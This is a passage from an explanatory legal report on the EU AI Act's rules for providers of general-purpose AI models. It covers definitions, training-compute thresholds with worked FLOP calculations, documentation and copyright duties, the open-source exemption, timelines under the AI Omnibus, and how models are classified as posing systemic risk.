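# Safety and security frameworks required of providers of general-purpose AI models under EU regulation

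## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Chapter V covers the large models that can write, program, translate and answer questions, and on which other companies build products. It places duties on companies that supply such models in the EU, wherever they are based, and heavier duties on companies whose models could do harm on a large scale. A company with the heavier duties can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's chapter on safety centres on the Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that sets out how the company assesses the most serious risks of its models and keeps them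 acceptable.

In EU law, a regulation applies directly to people and companies in every member country. National parliaments don't have to pass laws to carry it over, as they do for a directive. The standard closing formula is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, adopt a regulation together on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, points out that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, while the EU opted for binding rules.

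### A model and the systems built on it

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Article 3, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Article 3 does not define "AI model" on its own. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, partly fills this gap by explaining that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

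In a chatbot, the trained network is the model. The system is that network together with the chat window, the user accounts, and the filters on inputs and outputs. If a second company rents access to the same network and builds a tax-advice tool on it, the Act calls that company a downstream provider, because it provides a system that integrates a model. One company can be both a model provider and a downstream provider. Large AI developers usually are, since they sell access to their models and also run their own chatbots.

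The duties in Chapter V fall on the company that trained the general-purpose model, and they are the same whether its customers use the model to score loans or write poems. The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used. A bank's credit-scoring tool falls under those rules because of what the bank uses it for, and the tool's provider must comply with them.

Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which sorted AI systems by risk. The Act still sorts them this way, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels, from banned practices to uses with minimal or no risk. A system's level depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider intends it. This method works well for a tool that sorts CVs but badly for a general-purpose model, because thousands of other companies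 will put the model to uses its developer never listed, and its dangers may come from its capabilities themselves.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when the legislation was already well advanced. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council's version had some provisions on "general purpose AI systems", while the Parliament's had duties for providers of "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose models. Binding duties were still in dispute in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. On 9 December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a limited set of duties for all general-purpose models, a stricter set for the most capable ones, and codes of practice to supply the detail. The Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March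 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

### Which texts bind, and how strongly

Chapter V has only six articles (51 to 56), and its language is broad. For instance, a provider whose model poses systemic risk must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the article does not specify what level is adequate. Other texts have to supply the detail, and they differ considerably in legal force.

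The Act empowers the Commission to make two kinds of binding rules, delegated acts and implementing acts, which rank below the Act itself. The Commission can use a delegated act to supplement the Act or amend its non-essential parts. For example, it can change the training compute threshold above which the law presumes a model to have the most advanced capabilities, or revise the annexes that list what a provider must document. The Parliament and the Council each have three months, extendable by another three, to block a delegated act. The Commission uses an implementing act to settle how a rule works in practice, after a committee of national representatives has voted on the draft. Article 92(6) calls for an implementing act on how the Commission carries out its own model evaluations.

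Harmonised standards rank next. They are technical specifications that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it complies with its duties, to the extent that the standard covers them, unless they show otherwise.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but a code, unlike a standard, carries no presumption of conformity. Just before the duties took effect, the Commission and the member states confirmed that the Code of Practice of July 2025 was an adequate voluntary tool for this purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

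Article 56(6) originally allowed the Commission to approve a code such as this one by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the AI Omnibus, removed that power in July 2026. The legislators reasoned in recital 41 that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not strictly need formal approval. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment.

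After the edit, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved code of practice", although the approval procedure has been removed. The sensible reading, which Recital 41 supports, is that a code assessed as adequate is enough. Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still impose common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, and those rules would bind all providers.

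Commission guidelines have the least legal force. They give the Commission's interpretation of the law, for instance of which companies the rules on general-purpose models cover. They bind neither providers nor the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word on what the Act means. Still, a provider would be unwise to ignore them, because the Commission also enforces Chapter V. The sources with more legal force generally give less detail. For example, the Code describes at length what a safety framework should contain, a subject on which the Act gives very little detail.

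The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3(47), any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, and Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V.

### The calendar

The Act took effect in stages, and four dates matter for general-purpose models.

| Date | What happens | Basis in the AI Act |
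|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Article 113 |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on providers in Chapter V start to apply | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate, order measures and impose fines start to apply | Article 113, general date |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |

For a year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. Article 113 brought Chapter V forward to August 2025, but not the Commission's investigative powers, which are in a different chapter (Articles 88 to 94). Those powers started on the general date a year later. The chapter on penalties also started in August 2025, except for Article 101, its only article on fines for providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the AI Office as spending the year supporting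 implementation, receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

In the amended text published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, *Article 111* requires providers of general-purpose AI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2027.

Suppose a company released a model in the EU in June 2025. It owed nothing under Chapter V on the day of release, because the chapter did not yet apply. Nor did it owe anything for that model when the Commission's powers arrived in August 2026. Its duties for the model fall due on 2 August 2027, and from then on the Commission can enforce them. The extra time is a delay and not an exemption. (Operators of older high-risk systems have a better deal under Article 111(2): most of them stay outside the rules for as long as they make no significant change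 to the system's design.)

Suppose the same company released another model in September 2025. The duties applied to that model from the day of its release, but the Commission had no formal means of enforcing them until 2 August 2026, about eleven months later. In December 2026, the Commission can therefore investigate the company over its September model but not its June model, even if the two are closely related. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to document the basis for that analysis.

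The relevant date is when a company first makes the model available on the EU market. A model released in the United States in June 2025 but not in the EU until September is treated as a September release.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, if the original and modified versions of a model both reached the market before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came later, both must comply at once. Article 111(3) has no express rule for a harder case, such as a model from June 2025 that someone modifies in September. The deadline then depends on whether the modified version counts as a new model with a new provider.

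### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The EU did not delay the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, although reports that it had "delayed the AI Act" were common in 2026. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. Legislators separated it from the rest and fast-tracked it because deadlines for high-risk systems were close, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those deadlines would have started to take effect.

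The main postponement concerns high-risk AI systems. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as hiring, credit or policing, the requirements move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, they move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to recital 40, the requirements were postponed because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. A smaller postponement gives systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to meet the requirement for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content.

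The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. In Article 113, it replaces points (a) and (c) and adds a point (d). It does not change point (b), which set the August 2025 date for Chapter V, or the general date of 2 August 2026, on which the enforcement powers depend. In Article 111, it replaces paragraph 2 and adds paragraph 4, but keeps the rule for older models in paragraph 3. Within Chapter V, it amends only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. Wilson Sonsini also concluded that the Omnibus does not affect the start of enforcement in August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that start on schedule.

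The reasons for the delay would not easily have applied to general-purpose models. Their providers deal with the Commission, so they do not have to wait for 27 countries to set up authorities, and since July 2025 they had had the Code in place of the missing standards.

The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role, giving it exclusive charge of most AI systems developed within the same corporate group as their underlying model, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

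### Two levels of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, though open-source releases are exempt from some of its duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider based outside the EU generally also has to appoint a representative in the EU. These are mostly documentation and disclosure duties, and a provider can fulfil all of them without making its model safer.

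Article 55 adds to the duties in Article 53 for providers of models with systemic risk. These are broadly the most capable models, and the usual first indicator is the amount of compute used to train them. The European Commission's examples of the risks these providers must address include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, harm to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Article 55 sets out each of these duties in a sentence and gives no figure for how much testing,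 mitigation or protection is enough.

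## Which models and companies are covered, and the duties they all share

Chapter V of the AI Act applies to companies that are providers of general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. Article 3 defines these terms without giving numbers. The Commission's guidelines add some, so a company can usually work out whether Chapter V applies to it from figures it already has.

### The definition in Article 3(63)

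The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, splits the definition of a general-purpose AI model into its elements on its page *General-purpose AI models*. The definition begins with "an AI model, including where such an AI model is trained" on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word in a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Today's large language models are first trained this way, but the word "including" means that a model that learns by another method can also qualify.

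Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends mostly on the next two elements, generality and the competent performance of a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must perform them. The word "competently" does at least exclude a model that performs many tasks badly.

How the company supplies the model makes no difference, but it must be possible to integrate the model into a variety of downstream systems. A company that uses its model only in its own chatbot is still covered, because the test is whether others could build on the model. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

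Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

### The Commission's working test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which it approved in July 2025 and formally adopted that November, give an "indicative criterion" for whether a model is general-purpose. The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. Computer code counts as text. The Commission used this criterion instead of a list of tasks the model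 must perform because it decided that models and their uses vary too much for such a list.

Training compute grows with both the size of a model and the amount of data, so a single threshold can cover both. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission chose language as a criterion because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of abilities, but the Commission included them because they can produce varied output.

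The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is meant to match the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. To set it, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and its estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The match is loose, since the largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, fell below the threshold because its developer had trained it on relatively little data, while the smallest, with 600 million, was above it.

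The Commission's consultation draft had proposed a threshold ten times lower, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes in comparing the two versions. The Commission explains that universities and research non-profits had trained several of its original reference models purely for research. It decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

### Hard cases

The criterion is only a first indication, and the definition in the Act can override it in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets both conditions, because it generates text and its compute is ten times the threshold. But if transcription is all it can do competently, it is not a general-purpose model. The Commission reaches the same result for a model that only reads text aloud, one that composes songs from lyrics, and a sound-effects model that can produce speech but can't keep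 it consistent over a brief conversation.

Models for playing chess or forecasting the weather do not meet the criterion, however much compute they use, because they generate neither language nor images from text. The Commission says that a model that sharpens images does meet it because the model generates images, which is a little odd, since the criterion only mentions images generated from text. The model is still not general-purpose, because sharpening images is a narrow task.

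A capable model below the threshold is harder to classify. The Commission says it counts as a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently, but gives no worked example. For example, a developer might use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a small language model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and the result might write, translate and program well. The developer would have no duties based on compute alone, but it probably has the full set under Article 3(63) of the statute, which takes precedence over the guidelines.

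Distillation is likely to produce such cases, because the Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. Better training methods will produce more of them, since they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. The Commission says it may change its approach as technology evolves and may also use benchmarks. Until then, a developer just below the threshold would be wise to test how general its model is and record the results.

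### Counting training compute

For a typical large language model, the Commission gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work backwards through the network and calculate how each parameter should change.

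Training a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about seven times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a fourteenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the most advanced models. If the model generates text and can handle a normal range of tasks, its provider has the basic duties.

D counts a token each time it is used in training. One of the Commission's eight reference models was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. The formula also assumes a "dense" model, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, so using the total number would give too high a figure.

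A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the number of seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One reference model, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed would take about 17 days.

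The provider may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%, and it should document its assumptions. The 8-billion-parameter model is over the threshold even if the true figure is 30% lower than the estimate, but an error of that size could change whether the image generator is over it.

Providers count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging existing ones, it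 also counts the compute used to train them.

The cumulative compute figure leaves out compute used for evaluations and safety testing, for failed experiments whose results the developer discarded, and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. It also leaves out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. Some of these exclusions are generous to developers. For example, much of a distilled model's ability can come from compute that its own total leaves out.

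### Who the provider is

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it.

A company that commissions a model from another company and releases it under its own name is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to a public repository remains the provider, and the repository's owner does not become one. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission wants to judge such cases one by one.

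Many companies outside the EU sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. A California developer that opens its API to customers in France is a provider even if it has no office in the EU and the model's weights (the learned parameters) never leave the United States. This is because recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, and Article 2 covers providers wherever they are established. A developer that offers its model only inside a chatbot or a mobile app is also a provider.

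The Act recognises importers only of AI systems, so a European manufacturer that obtains a model abroad and builds it into a product does not count as the model's importer. Someone must still be the model's provider.

In the Commission's view, who counts as a model's provider depends on where the developer supplied the model and on what terms. Suppose a Korean developer supplies a model to a German carmaker in Germany, and the carmaker builds it into a voice assistant. The developer has placed the model on the EU market and is its provider. The carmaker is the provider of the voice assistant and must meet any rules that apply to that system.

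If the developer supplies the model to the carmaker in Korea and the assistant reaches the EU later, the Commission treats the model as entering the EU market with the assistant, and the Korean developer is again its provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems meant for the EU. If the carmaker sells the assistant in the EU anyway, the carmaker becomes the model's provider and has to document the model.

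The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to have a responsible provider. But its reading is a stretch, because Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the carmaker has done neither. The Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly.

### When a company modifies another company's model

Developers keep training their models after release, but the Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run (the long initial training that gives a model its general abilities) as a single model. The provider must therefore update the model's documentation when it builds a new version from the same run. If a provider released a model before August 2025 and fine-tunes it in 2026, it still has until August 2027 to bring the updated version into compliance.

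The Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission considers it one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is one third of that, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model becomes the provider of the modified model, while a company that uses 10^24 FLOP does not. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Since the number of parameters normally stays the same, a company would have to train that model on about 5 trillion more tokens, a third of the original amount, to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on a few million customer-service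 conversations would use far fewer tokens.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. Under a fixed threshold, a company could become a provider just because it started from a large model.

Often the modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed one:

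| Original model | Threshold if its training compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) presents these fallback figures as if they were the general rule, which can badly mislead anyone modifying a model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fallback is about one-seventh of the true threshold, and the gap can be wider for the largest models. If a developer keeps its compute figures secret, the Act may therefore cover customers it otherwise would not.

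A company that becomes a provider in this way has lighter duties than the original developer. Under recital 109, its documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the new data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the additional duties for such models.

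Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers, which makes it less clear who is modifying the model. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor.

The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the one-third compute threshold, so almost no one who adapts a model becomes a provider under that rule. But compute is a poor guide to some dangers, because a company can remove much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. The underlying test, whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk, could cover such a case. However, in its published answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions only the compute threshold.

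### The duties of every provider

Article 53 sets four main duties, and Article 54 adds a fifth for companies outside the EU. The last column of the table applies only to models that pose no systemic risk.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Free and open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | The AI Office, on request | Exempt |
| Information for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(b) | Companies that want to build the model into their systems | Exempt |
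| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | The Act names no recipient | Not exempt |
| Summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | The public | Not exempt |
| EU representative, Article 54 | The AI Office, through the representative | Exempt |

The technical documentation is the most detailed description of a model that the Act requires from every provider. Annex XI, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, requires the model's architecture, number of parameters, intended tasks, release date and licence. The provider must explain its main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must also describe where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned that data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and biases. It must give figures for training compute and known or estimated energy consumption. National authorities that need any of this information can ask the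 AI Office to request it for them.

Downstream developers get a shorter version under Annex XII. It leaves out the compute, the energy use and the reasons behind design choices, and adds practical details such as the maximum size of inputs and how the model interacts with other software. The information must also help these developers meet their own duties under the Act. A bank's supplier, for instance, can hardly document a credit-scoring tool properly without information about the model inside it. Providers may still protect their trade secrets, so how much they have to reveal is open to dispute.

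A downstream developer that gets too little information can now complain to the Commission, which opened a complaints channel shortly before enforcement began (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The channel covers alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice covers both sets of documentation. Its Model Documentation Form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. Signatories promise to keep the form up to date and to retain old versions for ten years. They also promise to answer downstream developers' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

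#### Copyright and training data

The copyright policy must deal in particular with "reservations of rights" under the 2019 copyright directive. The directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved that right. Many website owners do so in a machine-readable way. A provider must have the means to find such reservations and respect them.

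According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), this duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the provider places the model on the EU market. A company that trained its model in the United States therefore could not rely on American law alone. However, the rule about training location comes from recital 106, not Article 53 itself. Copyright is normally territorial, so a provider could well dispute how far a recital can extend it.

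The Code's Copyright chapter sets out five measures for meeting the duty. Signatories draw up and implement a copyright policy. When they collect data from the web, they do not circumvent paywalls or other technical protections, and they exclude sites that authorities in the EU have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers. They follow widely used ways of reserving rights, including robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may collect from a website. They take steps to stop their models reproducing protected works in their outputs. They also name a contact person to whom copyright holders can complain.

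The summary of training content is the only one of these documents that every provider has to publish. Providers must use the AI Office's template, which the Commission published on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. They must list the main datasets and, for data collected from the web, the most heavily used domains, but the template does not require them to list individual works. A newspaper can therefore find out that a provider used its website heavily, but not which articles the provider copied.

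Providers of models from before August 2025 may no longer have full records of their training data. The European Commission does not expect them to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

#### The representative in the EU

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before placing a model on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the text of the rule. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation available for ten years after the model's release and cooperates with the AI Office on request. The AI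 Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider, which gives it a contact within the EU.

If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaching its duties, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This may not happen often, because the provider chooses the representative and usually pays it.

### The exemption for free and open-source models

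Providers of free and open-source models do not have to draw up the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. The legislators reasoned in recital 102 that such models contribute to research and innovation, and that openness already gives the public much of the information the documentation would contain. But a company can publish a model's weights without revealing anything about the data used to train it, so open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content.

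To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Many models that their developers call "open" do not meet this licence condition. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

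A licence may require users to credit the developer or to pass the model on under comparable terms. The Commission also accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. This is in tension with its statement elsewhere in the guidelines that a licence should not restrict use except through terms on attribution and redistribution. A developer that wants to ban dangerous uses should probably keep the ban narrow and tie it to specific risks.

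The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. This includes charging for commercial use, or offering the model only on its own website and charging for access or showing paid advertisements there. It also includes collecting users' personal data in return for access, unless the provider uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. The provider may sell optional support or a premium version as long as the model itself remains freely available. The Commission makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, the smallest category of business in EU law.

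Articles 53(2) and 54(6) withdraw the open-source exemption for models with systemic risk, however open the licence. Published weights let outsiders run and study a model, but they do not show how its developer tested it or what the tests found, which Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, which makes it more important for the AI Office to have this documentation.

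## When a model counts as posing systemic risk

A provider has the heavier duties of Article 55 only if its model is in the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Most models in the class qualify because their developers trained them with more than 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding that number only creates a presumption, though, and the underlying definitions contain no figures.

### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

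Article 3(65) of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model to the companies that build on it and their customers.

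A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen poses a systemic risk even if nobody has tried it yet, because the harm is foreseeable and every product that uses the model could pass on the same ability. A chatbot that gives one taxpayer bad advice does harm, but the harm is not systemic. The words "specific to" in the definition probably also exclude ordinary spam, since small, old models can write it well.

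Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. This is a relative standard, so it rises whenever a better model appears. OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the most advanced models when it came out in March 2023, but a new model that only matched it today would be far behind the leaders and would lack high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

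A threshold defined relative to the most advanced models is a little awkward for a safety rule, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a rival company releases a better one. The Commission concentrates on the leading models because they advance the state of the art and may therefore bring new risks.

### Two routes into the class

Under Article 51(1), a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is unchanged in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the AI Omnibus (European Commission, *Article 51*).

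Compute is therefore evidence of capability, not the legal condition itself. Article 51(1)(a) calls for an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Read literally, it covers a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that equals the best models on difficult tests. But the Act does not specify which tests count or what score is enough, and the Commission's published answers call this route the "compute threshold condition". A provider whose model falls below the threshold is unlikely to voluntarily classify it as posing systemic risk.

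The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The first three, as listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy use. These mostly measure size. The others cover the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its numbers of business and private users. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for the models inside AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

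Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria and sets only one numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Suppose a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP becomes the standard for customer service across Europe and has 50,000 business users. The Commission could probably designate it, because Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* supports this reading by treating reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to those capabilities, which this model lacks, so its provider could reasonably argue in court that popularity alone is not enough.

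### From notification to the public list

As the first step in the procedure, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition on high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must contain the information needed to show this, which for the compute threshold means an estimate of training compute and the method behind it.

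Take a developer that plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The Commission's approximation for training compute gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 20% above the threshold. On 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, the training run would take about 28 days. It would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens, with a sixth of the data still to go. If the developer settles its plans on 1 March and starts training on 1 April, the dates are roughly these:

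| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer fixes the model's size and data, and so knows that it will exceed the threshold |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 April | Training starts |
| 24 April | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 April | Training ends |
| 8 May | Two weeks after the run passed the threshold |

The developer has to notify the Commission before training starts, nearly eight weeks earlier than if the two-week notification period began only when the model passed the threshold. According to Recital 112, companies plan large training runs and reserve the computing power in advance, so they can know before training is complete whether a model will reach the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two weeks start when a provider can reasonably foresee that its model will reach the threshold.

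A developer that trains a 150-billion-parameter model on the same data uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and has nothing to notify. If it later decides to add reinforcement learning (further training in which the model is rewarded for good answers) using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts with that decision, because cumulative compute includes training after the main run.

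#### Arguing against classification

When it sends its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. According to the European Commission, the provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Suitable evidence includes benchmark results and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute.

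The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission must reject its arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider cannot show that the model presents no systemic risks. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must meet all the duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that did nothing has been in breach since then. A provider whose arguments succeeded must notify the Commission again if the facts change materially or prove wrong or incomplete.

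The word "exceptionally" may become inaccurate. The leading models now use far more than 10^25 FLOP, so a growing number of models can exceed the threshold and still be well behind the leaders. Each of their providers has a plausible argument under Article 3(64), and the Commission has to examine each argument separately.

#### Designation, reassessment and the list

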